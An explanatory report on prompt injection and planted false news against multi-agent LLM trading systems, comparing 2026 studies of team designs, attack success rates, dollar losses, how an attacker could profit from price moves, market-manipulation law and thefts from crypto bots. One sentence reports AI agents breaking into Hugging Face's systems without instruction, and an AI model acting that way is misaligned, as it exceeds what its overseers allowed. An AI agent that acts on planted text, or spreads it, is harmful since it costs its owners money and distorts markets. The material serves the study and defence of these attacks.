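Planted text can also reach a trading agent through a report by another agent that read it. Developers split the work among several agents so that specialists look at a trade from different angles, and an owner might expect one of them to catch a false story. In three studies from 2026, most teams resisted attacks better than a single agent did, but the studies differ on which kind of team is safest.

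### Roles and ways of combining reports

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among agents much as an investment firm would. Analysts read material such as company accounts, news, social posts or price patterns, and each writes a report. Two researchers debate the reports, one arguing for buying and the other against. A trader uses the debate to propose an order, risk managers check it against the account's limits, and a fund manager approves or rejects it. Many teams are simpler. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as a manager who coordinates several specialised analysts.

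Usually only the analysts read text from outside, so the effect of a false story depends on how the team combines their reports.

| Method | What happens to a false report | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The next agent reads it and passes on its own version | The last agent in the chain |
| One decision maker | It arrives alongside the other analysts' reports | The agent that reads them all |
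| Peer revision | The other analysts read it and may change their own reports | The team averages the revised reports |
| Debate | The analysts repeat or challenge it over several rounds | A trader who reads the debate |
| Vote | It counts as one vote | The majority |

### Attacks on each role

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a simplified version of the TradingAgents team in which the risk manager makes the final decision. The team ran on GPT-4.1 and made one decision a day on each of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin over the 61 trading days from January to March 2026, for a total of 305 decisions. This period falls after GPT-4.1's training data ends, so the model couldn't have already learned how prices moved.

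The researchers tested two attackers. One can plant content on websites that the analysts read but has no access to the team. The other can tamper with one agent's prompt, which would require an insider or a compromised component.

Na and colleagues use a strict definition of success. If the attacker wants the team to buy, the researchers exclude the days when it would have bought anyway. The remaining days are "attackable", and an attack on one of those days succeeds only if the team switches to BUY. A change from SELL to HOLD counts as a failure.

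| Role attacked | What the attacker does | ASR, target SELL | ASR, target BUY |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaces 10% of articles with false stories | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Adds instructions to 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Makes one researcher argue for the target whatever the evidence | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Replaces its objective, so that it trades against the analysts' advice | 18.0% | 13.8% |
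| Risk manager | Adds a false directive that suspends the risk rules and favours the target | 95.5% | 98.9% |

False news changed about a fifth of the decisions it could have changed, and adding more helped the attacker only a little. With BUY as the target, the ASR rose from 19% when a tenth of the articles were false to 28% at 40% and 31% at 80%. A real attacker might do better, because each false article in the test kept the numerical sentiment score of the genuine article it replaced. A very positive false story could therefore have a poor score, which may have made the analyst less likely to rely on it.

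The averages also combine very different results for different assets. Without an attack, the team never chose to buy Tesla, and false good news made it buy on only 5% of Tesla days. Tesla days make up a third of the attackable days for the BUY target, and excluding them raises the ASR from 19% to 26%.

The corrupted researcher did more damage, especially when it argued for buying. An honest bullish researcher also argues for buying, so the attack mainly let it ignore the evidence and use pressure tactics such as fear of missing out. Na and colleagues suggest that the attack worked well because the team already tended towards buying. But they also use this tendency to explain why false news, planted instructions and the trader's new objective worked less well for BUY than for SELL. Both explanations could be right, but the study doesn't test either.

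When the researchers repeated the attacks on a subset of 50 decisions, the ASR differed between runs by 4.2 percentage points on average, so the small gap between the news analyst and the trader means little. They don't report how often the team's decision changed when they reran a day without an attack. Chance could therefore account for some of the lower figures in the table.

### Why the risk manager's figure is so high

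The directive to the risk manager worked almost every time. The risk manager makes the final decision in this team, so the result doesn't show that risk managers are easier to fool than other agents. If the analysts, the researchers and the trader all favour HOLD but a false directive tells the risk manager to buy, the team buys, because no other agent reviews the decision. If the attacker corrupts the trader instead, an uncorrupted risk manager still reviews the proposal and can reject it.

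The two attacks also used different instructions. The risk manager received a directive to favour a particular decision, while the trader received a new objective of doing the opposite of what the analysts advised. For the trader, Na and colleagues also left out the days when the team would have held, so every success required a reversal from BUY to SELL or from SELL to BUY, which is probably harder than turning a HOLD into a BUY. They didn't isolate the effect of final authority, which would have required giving the trader the same directive or adding another agent to check the risk manager's decision. They also don't attribute the high figure to the role itself.

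Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that placing the agent that looks for danger before the agent that acts also has a weakness, because the acting agent may be free to ignore the warning. Putting the risk check last makes it binding, but it also makes the risk manager the most valuable agent to corrupt. If a fund manager approves every order, as in the original TradingAgents, the fund manager would be the most valuable target instead.

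### How one corrupted vote can win

In a second set of tests, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, who covered market prices, social media and news. They varied how the team combined the three reports, and in one version the majority decided.

A majority vote protects the team when both honest analysts agree on an action other than the one the attacker wants. If they choose HOLD and the corrupted analyst chooses BUY, the team holds by two votes to one. But if one honest analyst already favours BUY, the corrupted analyst's vote creates a majority and the team buys.

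The chance of success is then roughly

$$\text{ASR} \approx q \, c$$

where $c$ is the share of attackable days on which at least one honest analyst votes BUY, and $q$ is the chance that the corrupted analyst votes BUY as the attacker intends. With GPT-4.1, $c$ was 44.6%. If false news always produced a BUY vote, $q$ would be 1 and the expected ASR would be 44.6%. The measured figure was 44.2%.

The close match is probably partly coincidence, given how simple this account is. Instructions planted in social posts succeeded on 51.2% of attackable days, which is more than the formula allows for any value of $q$. Perhaps the honest analysts sometimes voted differently in the attacked run, or $c$ depends on which analyst the attacker corrupts. Corrupted analysts also didn't always vote as the attacker intended. With two of them, the attack should succeed whenever both vote BUY, but the ASR was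 68.7%, so on the other days at least one of them didn't vote BUY.

The vote was much more effective against attempts to cause a sale. Without an attack, this team chose SELL only once in 305 decisions. A corrupted vote to sell was rarely matched by a second, and false bad news succeeded on 0.7% of attackable days.

### The same analysts, combined in four ways

The next table gives the results for all four versions of the team with GPT-4.1. The attacker corrupted one analyst at a time, using false news against the news analyst, planted instructions against the social media analyst, and an altered objective against the market analyst.

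| Attack and target | Vote | Peer revision | Sequence | One decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news, SELL | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Planted instructions, SELL | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Altered objective, SELL | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| False news, BUY | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Planted instructions, BUY | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Altered objective, BUY | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

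The team with one decision maker had the highest ASR in four of the six rows. To interpret the pattern, Na and colleagues devised a score for how much of a false signal each design preserves:

$$\text{APS} = \frac{1 - p}{1 + k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of stages that combine or revise the reports before the decision, and $p$ is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it doesn't. One decision maker scores 1, a sequence 1/2, peer revision 1/3 and a vote 0. The researchers assumed that each stage dilutes a false report and that a majority discards it. The four designs' results, averaged over all the attacks, have a correlation of 0.85 with the score. But that correlation is based on only four points, and the researchers devised the score after seeing the results. Across the individual runs with both models they tested, the correlation was only 0.18.

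A simpler pattern fits GPT-4.1's results about as well. Without an attack, the voting team chose SELL once, the peer-revision team 8 times, the sequence 18 times and the single decision maker 34 times. Attack success rates (ASR) follow the same order in all three SELL rows. Excluding the voting team, the ASR for false news and planted instructions with a BUY target also follows how often each team bought without an attack. If a team often comes close to trading anyway, a weaker attack may be enough to make it trade. If so, the design matters because it changes how readily the team trades, and the number of stages matters little.

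The results were less orderly with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model. False bad news worked best against the peer-revision team, at 29%, compared with 17% for the single decision maker. Na and colleagues think the honest analysts may have picked up the false signal from the corrupted report when they revised their own. Qwen's teams also bought so often without an attack that only 45 to 106 of roughly 300 decisions were attackable with a BUY target, which makes those percentages less reliable.

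All four team designs resisted the attacks better than a single agent with the same inputs, at least when the target was BUY. Across the three attacks, the single agent's ASR was 70% with GPT-4.1, compared with 29% to 48% for the teams. With Qwen3, it was 88%, compared with 60% to 82% for the teams.

### Three teams that read the same false news

Wang and Saxena tested their false news on teams in which the agents passed reports in sequence, reported to an aggregator or debated. In every team, the same trader made the final decision. They used eight stocks and one false item for each of the five techniques, and ran each combination five times.

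| Technique | Single agent | Sequence | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| False indicator panel | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Staged agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Vague sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Mean | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

These figures measure each team against the single agent's benign baseline, so a team that rarely traded could look resistant. Wang and Saxena therefore also compared each team with its own benign decisions. The ASR rose to 31% for the sequence, 9.5% for the aggregator and 83.5% for the debate, but their order stayed the same. Without an attack, the team with an aggregator traded one of the eight stocks, as did the single agent, but eight decisions are too few to show a small difference in caution.

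In every run with every team, the false story's key words reappeared in the output of at least one agent before the trader. The sequence and the aggregator helped only at the last step, when the trader read a cautious summary and chose not to act. Wang and Saxena report that in the debate, the analysts discussed the story until it looked like a conclusion they had all reached themselves.

Wang and Saxena's earlier test of wording suggests another reason. The false report of an arrest stopped working when they removed its source or its urgent tone, and an agent that summarises a report could easily drop both. The debate gave the trader the full record, so more of the original wording may have reached the trader. They didn't compare the wording that the trader received in each team, so this is a guess.

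Wang and Saxena also credit the aggregator with checking the claim against other analysts' independent assessments. But the analysts all read the same feed, though from different viewpoints. They could compare a false panel with the real indicators, but they had no second source to confirm an arrest. The low attack success rate for false facts may therefore reflect a general reluctance to act on dramatic news. To test this, Wang and Saxena would have to show the same team a genuine report of an arrest.

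An attacker didn't need to know that a team used debate. On a separate set of six stocks, Wang and Saxena added a false claim that analysts had unanimously agreed to sell. This raised the attack success rate from 97% to 100% for the debate and from 83% to 100% for the single agent. The claim was persuasive with or without debate, and the debate's rate had little room to rise.

### Why the studies disagree about central decisions

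The single decision maker was often the most exposed design in Na and colleagues' study, while the aggregator was the safest in Wang and Saxena's. The findings conflict less for false news, the only kind of attack that both studies used on their teams.

| Na and colleagues, false news only | Sequence | One decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SELL | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, BUY | 41.6% | 23.6% |
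| Qwen3, SELL | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, BUY | 77.6% | 66.7% |

The single decision maker did better than the sequence in three comparisons and about as well in the fourth. With GPT-4.1, the single decision maker's highest figures came from the analyst with an altered objective. Wang and Saxena also found a central aggregator safer than a sequence, but they never corrupted an agent inside a team.

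The two studies are harder to reconcile on the size of the protection. Their single agents started from similar levels, 70% in Na and colleagues' study and 75% in the other. The aggregator cut the 75% to 9%, while Na and colleagues' decision maker still had an average ASR of about 39% across the same three BUY attacks.

The teams' designs only partly explain this. In Na and colleagues' team, the agent that reads the analysts' reports also makes the decision. Wang and Saxena's aggregator writes a briefing for a separate trader, so it rewrites the false story before the trader acts. But this aggregator should have had the harder job, because all of Wang and Saxena's analysts had access to the false story, whereas Na and colleagues corrupted only one analyst's material.

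The choice of model could also matter. Wang and Saxena's agents used GPT-4o-mini. Na and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the decision and a smaller version of it for the analysts. The order of their results changed when they switched to Qwen3. Neither group has tested its design on the other's models.

Wang and Saxena count any change of action, while Na and colleagues count only a change to the attacker's target. This difference affects the percentages more than the ranking of team designs. Each study applied its own rule to all its teams, so the rule alone is unlikely to make the safest design rank as the weakest.

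A less obvious difference is that Wang and Saxena labeled their false items as adversarial by default and mention no exception for the teams, whereas Na and colleagues mixed their false articles in with real ones. A risk evaluator or an aggregator could have used the label to warn the trader, in which case the 9% would be too low for a real attack. The label can't explain everything, because the debate team presumably saw it too and still acted on the story.

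*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a 2026 survey of security in multi-agent systems, points out that changing the design can also change who shares information, who has authority and who checks the result. The same design may therefore raise the risk with one model and lower it with another. Running both central designs on one model, with the same unlabelled stories, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the design.

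### A month of negative posts

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a false mood spreads through a team of agents. The basic team had separate analysts for social posts, news and company fundamentals, and a coordinator that combined their reports. The team ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares from 1 November to 1 December 2021.

The attacker could write a limited number of plausible posts about Apple each day. One version of the attacker chose good or bad news at random, and another always wrote bad news. The researchers assumed that the posts would get into the feed, and adjusted the daily limit so that false posts made up between 15% and 75% of the posts the social media analyst read.

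They measured the effect on each agent's forecasts. For a single stock over $T$ days, the belief shift is

$$\text{BSS} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( f_t^{\text{attack}} - f_t^{\text{clean}} \right)$$

where $f_t$ is the agent's forecast on day $t$, with and without the attack. A negative value means that the forecasts became more pessimistic.

When 15% of the posts were false and negative, the social media analyst's forecasts fell by 0.78 and the coordinator's by 0.41. At 75%, they fell by 1.41 and 0.59. The coordinator passed on roughly half of the shift, presumably because the other two analysts hadn't read the false posts. The team's return for the month was 0.6 percentage points lower with the smallest share of false posts and 4.4 points lower with the largest. Returns were slightly higher with random posts than without them.

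Sua and colleagues then changed how the agents were coordinated and gave some coordinators new instructions. In one design, one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, another only for reasons to sell, and a third combined their views. In another, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, and a fourth gave less weight to any view that differed from the others. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when 75% of the posts were false and negative.

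| Design | Final forecast, GPT-4o-mini | Return, GPT-4o-mini | Final forecast, Qwen2.5-7B | Return, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.39 | −5.4 points | −1.86 | −4.7 points |
| One coordinator | −0.59 | −4.4 points | −0.87 | −6.1 points |
| Two coordinators | −0.48 | −1.4 points | −0.88 | −1.9 points |
| Buy and sell coordinators | −0.59 | −1.3 points | −0.37 | −0.9 points |
| Paired sources | −0.40 | −0.8 points | −0.33 | −0.7 points |

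The paired design lost the least with both models. The coordinator that compared news with fundamentals barely changed its forecasts, because the attacker hadn't tampered with either source. This protection depends on the attacker being able to write only social posts, and Sua and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could also plant news articles.

The evidence for separate buy and sell coordinators is mixed. With GPT-4o-mini, the team's final forecast became just as pessimistic as it did with one ordinary coordinator, but the team lost much less money. Something other than resistance to the false mood must have limited the loss, but a month of trading in one stock is too little data to identify it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the coordinators' instructions reduced the shift in the forecast by more than half.

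Sua and colleagues' claim that the single agent was the most brittle design with both models doesn't hold on every measure. The Qwen team with one coordinator lost more than the single agent when 60% or 75% of the posts were false. Sua and colleagues emphasise the Sharpe ratio, which compares an account's return with its volatility, but they warn that it is unstable over short periods. GPT-4o-mini's training data probably covers November 2021, so the model may have been trained on information about how Apple's shares performed. The attacker always pushed towards pessimism, which could have helped the account if the price had been falling.

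Sua and colleagues also attacked the TradingAgents team. At the largest dose, its social media analyst's forecasts fell by 1.37, but the combined forecast fell by only 0.15. This team uses debate, which gave no protection in Wang and Saxena's study. One possible reason for the difference is that TradingAgents assigns its two researchers to opposite sides, so they can't both adopt the false story, while Wang and Saxena's analysts were free to agree. But that safeguard depends on neither researcher being corrupted. When Na and colleagues corrupted one side of a similar debate, the team made the attacker's trade on about half of the attackable days.

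## What the victim loses and what the attacker can gain

When an attack changes a trading decision, the agent owner's account might lose money, gain money or end up unchanged, depending on what it already held and where the price went next. Researchers therefore need a test other than the attack success rate (ASR) to find out what the changed decisions cost.

### The price of one changed decision

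Na and colleagues ran such a test on the team they had attacked role by role. They gave a simulated account $100,000 to trade one asset over the first three months of 2026. A BUY put all the account's cash into the asset at that day's closing price, a SELL sold everything, and a HOLD changed nothing. The researchers then replaced one day's decision with the one the attack had produced, left every other day alone and compared the final balances, counting failed attacks as $0.

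| Attack | ASR | Mean change per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher argues for the target whatever the evidence | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| False directive to the risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Instructions planted in social posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader's objective replaced | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The directive to the risk manager almost always worked, but a typical success did not change the final balance. If the account has already put all its money into Nvidia, turning a HOLD into a BUY does nothing because there is no cash left to invest. A false SELL also has no effect on an account that holds only cash. Even when the attack does change the position, the team's next genuine decision may change it back.

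Replacing the trader's objective usually lost money when it worked, but a few days with large gains made the mean positive. Na and colleagues conclude that ranking attacks by ASR can misrepresent the harm they do. Ranking them by these dollar figures would also be unwise, because every mean is less than 0.1% of the account, they give no margins of error, and the backtest leaves out trading costs.

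### Attacks that continue for weeks

The effect of an attack on one day is a poor guide to the effect of an attack that continues every day. Na and colleagues also replayed the whole three months with attacks that pushed their four teams of analysts towards buying. The table shows each team's return minus the return from buying the asset at the start and keeping it (buy-and-hold), in percentage points, averaged over the five assets.

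| Team | No attack | False news | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Peer revision | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| One decision maker | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Sequence | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

False news lowered the voting team's return by 12 percentage points, or about $12,000 on a $100,000 account. The loss was probably this large because the team was so cautious without an attack. It chose BUY in only 11 of 305 decisions, so its accounts probably spent most of the quarter in cash, which does better than buy-and-hold when prices fall. The false news made the team buy. If it still hardly ever sold, it stayed invested and earned roughly what buy-and-hold earned. If so, the loss came from a market decline that the team would otherwise have avoided, and the same attack in a rising quarter might have improved its return.

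Wang and Saxena tested both false good news and false bad news. Their single agent traded six stocks over two months, with $20,000 of buying power for each, half of it borrowed. Its orders filled at the next day's opening price, so it couldn't profit from information it didn't yet have. A single false item had little effect. Accounts ended $30 better off on average after false good news and $125 better off after false bad news, differences that ordinary market movements could easily produce.

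They then repeated the false item throughout the two months. The bullish campaign made several supposed sources appear to agree, and each false item led the agent to spend $16,000 to $17,000 of its $20,000 buying power on stock. The bearish campaign used the false report of a chief executive's arrest, which made the agent sell or stay out of the market.

| Stock | Bullish: change in final balance | Bullish: change in maximum drawdown | Bearish: change in final balance | Bearish: change in maximum drawdown |
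|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points | $0 | 0.0 points |
| Google | +$668 | +6.5 points | −$783 | −4.5 points |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 points | +$353 | −5.6 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points | −$799 | −8.1 points |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 points | −$670 | −4.7 points |
| Mean | +$1,309 | +7.9 points | −$309 | −4.1 points |

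The average victim made money from the bullish campaign, but Micron alone accounts for more than 60% of the total gain. The median gain was $746. Buying more than planned was profitable for five of the six stocks, though it might not have been over a different two months.

The owner of the Microsoft account finished $503 ahead but had still lost control of it. An attacker's false story had led the agent to hold about 1.6 times the owner's own money in one stock. The attacker chose the direction of the bet, but whether it made money depended on the market. A 10% fall in the stock would have cost the owner about $1,600, and the account's largest drop from its peak was much bigger than it would have been without the attack.

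Results from six stocks over two months can't establish an average loss, and neither can the 17.7-point worst case that Rizvani and colleagues found with altered headlines. Wang and Saxena say their debate team made the same kind of forced trades as the single agent, but they don't give dollar results for the team.

### How an attacker could profit

The money a victim loses doesn't automatically go to the attacker. An attacker who tricks an agent into sending coins from its wallet receives them directly. But if a poisoned agent buys a stock that then falls, the gain goes to whoever sold it the shares, so the attacker has to trade as well to profit.

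An attacker could profit by trading ahead of the victims, either buying before the agents do and selling once their buying has raised the price, or betting on a fall before false bad news makes them sell. The attacker could also take the other side of the agents' trades, selling them shares at an inflated price or buying from them at a depressed one. Both methods require capital, a brokerage account and quick execution, which Wang and Saxena assume their attacker doesn't have. But many people have a brokerage account and some savings, so the bigger obstacle is probably moving the price far enough.

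Economists often describe price impact, the effect of orders on the price, with a simple rule:

$$\Delta p = \lambda Q$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the price change as a fraction of the price, and $Q$ is the net order flow (the dollar value of buying minus selling). The number $\lambda$, known as Kyle's lambda, is larger for stocks that fewer people trade.

For a thinly traded stock, Wang and Saxena take $\lambda$ to be around $10^{-7}$ and estimate that one agent would lose $5 to $20 to slippage on a $16,000 order. They don't state the units of $\lambda$ clearly, but the estimate works if $\lambda$ is the fractional price change per dollar traded. The order then raises the price by 0.16%, and the agent pays about half of that increase on average, or roughly $13 in total.

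Suppose that 20 agents each buy $16,000 of the same stock, $320,000 in total, and that the attacker bought some shares beforehand. The second value of $\lambda$ below is an assumed value for a very heavily traded stock. The example ignores fees and assumes that nobody else trades and that the attacker sells before the price falls back.

| Illustrative result | Thinly traded, $\lambda = 10^{-7}$ | Heavily traded, $\lambda = 10^{-10}$ |
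|---|---|---|
| Price rise caused by the agents | 3.2% | 0.0032% |
| Attacker's profit on $10,000 of shares | $320 | $0.32 |
| Attacker's profit on $100,000 of shares | $3,200 | $3.20 |

The attack would be worthless in the heavily traded stock unless far more agents took part. It could be profitable in the thinly traded one, but fewer agents probably follow such a stock. The experiments provide little evidence about thinly traded stocks. Wang and Saxena's backtest used large and medium-sized companies, and Na and colleagues warn that their five well-known assets may not represent securities with less news coverage.

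Wang and Saxena estimate, but did not measure, a profit of around $10 per agent from trading ahead. A language model can write the false post for less than a cent, and the same post reaches every agent that reads the feed. In a traditional pump-and-dump scheme, the attacker buys a stock, promotes it to raise the price and then sells. Wang and Saxena point out that the cost of such a scheme grows with the trading volume the attacker has to generate, whereas poisoned agents supply that volume.

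### Would many agents trade together?

A false post would be much more dangerous if thousands of agents reacted to it in the same way within seconds. Wang and Saxena think this is likely because agents read the same public feeds and rely on a few models. Human traders tend to disagree about a story, so some take the other side of the trade and limit the price change. If most agents agree, fewer traders take the other side.

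Wang and Saxena describe how the effect could grow. A burst of buy orders uses up the shares on offer at the best price, so the price jumps. Programs that follow price trends may treat the jump as a real change in demand and buy too. When the price falls, the first sales may trigger other investors' stop-loss orders, which cause more sales. A burst near the end of the day could distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings. Wang and Saxena didn't simulate any of this, because their backtest covers one account at a time and leaves out how that account's orders move the price.

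The best support for the claim is that the false stories Wang and Saxena blended into the news feed often worked on all four models they tried. But the models all had the same trading instructions, whereas real owners write different strategies. Changing the trading mode alone greatly changed how often the attacks succeeded.

Some evidence also suggests that models trade differently from one another. In 2025 the AI company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on the crypto platform Hyperliquid. Bug.hr's *Robinhood otvorio API za AI agente* reports that the models' approaches differed considerably and that the models were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in their instructions. This counts against the idea that similar models will always make the same trades. It is weaker evidence about how they would react to false news, because models that disagree on an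 ordinary day might still all sell after a false report of an arrest.

Agents also act at different times. Some check the news once a day, and some wait for their owners to approve trades. Interactive Brokers makes users review every order, according to The Daily Upside's *Robinhood’s New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*. Approval may take hours, and by then the company in the news story may have denied it.

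If the agents in 1% of Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent accounts each bought $16,000 of one stock, they would spend about $24 million. With the illustrative $\lambda$ for a heavily traded stock, this would raise the price by 0.24%. With the value for a thinly traded stock, the formula gives an unrealistic 240%, because it is linear and only works for fairly small orders. This rough calculation also assumes that these accounts have as much buying power as Wang and Saxena's, which may be far from true.

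#### The 2013 Associated Press tweet

A hacker group called the Syrian Electronic Army once moved the whole US market with one false Associated Press tweet, which said there had been explosions at the White House and President Obama was injured. The market fell by $136 billion, but prices soon recovered most of that loss. The people who sold near the bottom bore the lasting losses, and those who bought from them gained.

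The case shows that false news can spread through a market faster than people can correct it. It doesn't show what an unknown account could do, and it happened long before anyone traded with today's language models. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated traders reacted to the news, so they can't use the case to estimate how many agents it would take to cause a similar fall.

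That number is still unknown for agents. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how many agents follow the same feed, how much money they control, how quickly they act and how many would make the same trade. They would also need a simulated market in which the agents' orders move the price and other traders can respond.

### How market-manipulation law treats false information

Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC has to prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive, though courts generally accept recklessness too. Someone who invents an arrest to move a share price fits this description whether people or programs read the post. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* notes that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has its own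 rules against manipulative trading, but these apply to brokers and their staff, so they offer little help against an anonymous poster.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans spreading information, including rumours, that is likely to give false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. The ban applies if the person spreading the information knew, or ought to have known, that it was false, which is easier to prove than intent. The person doesn't have to trade or make a profit. The EU's crypto markets law, MiCA, contains a similar ban.

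These rules are harder to apply to text that only a machine can see. In US law, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, but no investor sees a phrase hidden in a web page's code. Prosecutors might instead rely on Rule 10b-5's separate ban on schemes to defraud.

The manipulation could also be hard to detect. Market surveillance often looks for fake orders, such as those a trader places and then cancels to mislead others. A poisoned agent places genuine orders with its owner's money, so the evidence of manipulation is in the post rather than the trades.

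Intent is harder to prove if an AI agent makes up and spreads the false story by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human telling them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks whether anything could substitute for scienter (intent to deceive) if a similar incident hit the securities markets with no person behind it.

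### What regulators and lawmakers said in 2026

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in May that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he also warned that errors could spread at an alarming speed if many firms adopted the same tools. His principle clearly applies to a broker that builds its own agent, but it is harder to apply when the broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model and the customer connects the two, because any of the three could be said to have deployed the agent.

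Members of Congress pressed regulators on this gap. On 2 June, Senator Warner (2026) urged the Treasury to bring interested parties together and clarify how financial firms may use AI agents. Three weeks later, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions. They asked whether using a third-party agent reduces a broker's obligations, what liability AI developers bear and whether the SEC requires limits on positions and order sizes. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed herding among similar agents and the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, prompt injection or social media rumours.

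They asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reported no public reply by 13 August. It also reported that the chairman's July statement on the SEC's agenda included no planned rule on agent trading. The SEC may have replied privately, and it had no legal duty to meet the deadline.

Officials have since told firms to apply existing rules. In October, FINRA's chief information officer said that firms' supervisory obligations don't change because of AI, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. That month, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might be "too limited and too late", according to *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026). *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* (Corso, 2026) reports that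 the SEC also plans to examine how well financial firms that use AI protect themselves against cyberattacks. Such checks might catch a broker with a compromised data tool, but they wouldn't stop a customer's own agent from acting on a false post.

The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the AI. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or arranges credit.

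### Who bears a customer's loss

For now, the customer usually bears the loss from a harmful trade. Finder's *What happens to your money* compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's customers accept all risk for trades their agents make. Public holds customers solely responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them and for checking its instructions before they activate it. Coinbase registered a separate product, Coinbase Advisor, as a fiduciary, which means it has a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, but its customers are still responsible for their own trading.

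These terms may not settle every dispute, because a disclaimer doesn't necessarily release a company from its regulatory duties. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to say which of those duties still apply.

Investor insurance doesn't cover this kind of loss. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a US brokerage firm fails, covers up to $500,000 in missing assets, including up to $250,000 in cash. It doesn't pay when an investment loses value or when a customer acts on bad advice. A poisoned agent's owner still has every share the agent bought, so nothing is missing from the account.

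A customer can ask the broker to review the trade. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which should help if the agent ignored a clear limit. The comparison would help less if the customer told the agent to trade on news and it sold because of a false story that a chief executive had been arrested, since the agent would have followed its instructions. The customer would then have to seek compensation from the AI developer, whose liability is unsettled, or find out who wrote the story.

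## Thefts from deployed AI trading agents, and how they differ from conventional bot exploits

All confirmed attacks on deployed AI agents that handle money are thefts from crypto wallets. An attacker who steals coins from an agent's wallet profits directly, without having to trade. The blockchain, a public record of transfers, shows which address received the coins. Thieves were already robbing conventional bots, and some recent thefts that reporters have linked to AI may have used those older methods.

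### How attackers exploit conventional bots

The simplest method of theft is to steal the keys that sign transfers. Many crypto bots run inside the messaging app Telegram, create wallets for their users and hold the keys themselves, so one break-in can expose thousands of people. On 7 September 2026 a new Ethereum address began emptying old wallets, at one point about 20 a minute, and continued until the next evening. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found that a Telegram bot called LootBot had created all of them. LootBot doesn't trade, but collects tokens that crypto projects give away, and like many trading bots it holds its users' keys. The typical wallet had sent nothing for almost three years, so people were still at risk long after they had stopped using the bot.

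Victims can't always tell where a key leaked. In May 2026 a trader lost more than $200,000 from two wallets in under an hour. Analysts suspected a leak connected to the trading bot SIGMA, according to Coinlive's *Wallets Drained Across Ethereum, Base And BSC In Under An Hour* (2026), but this was only an early theory.

Faulty code can give an attacker control without a stolen key. In September 2024 an attacker took about $3 million from eleven users of the trading bot Banana Gun. QuillAudits, a security firm, traced the theft to a flaw in the bot's code for receiving Telegram messages. It let the attacker intercept messages and send ether out of users' wallets while they were using the bot.

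Other attackers distort the market that the bot reads instead of tampering with the bot itself. In spoofing, a trader places orders that they intend to cancel, so that others misjudge supply and demand. In 2011 the US futures trader Michael Coscia used a program that placed a small order he wanted filled and much larger orders on the opposite side, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in under three months. In 2015 a jury convicted him in the first criminal case under a 2010 US law against spoofing.

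An attacker can also move a price that other programs rely on. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg bought so much of a thinly traded token that its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango Markets, an automated lending platform, used a price oracle, which is a service that reports market prices to programs on a blockchain. The oracle reported the new price, and the platform let him withdraw about $110 million against his position in the token. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the convictions the next year.

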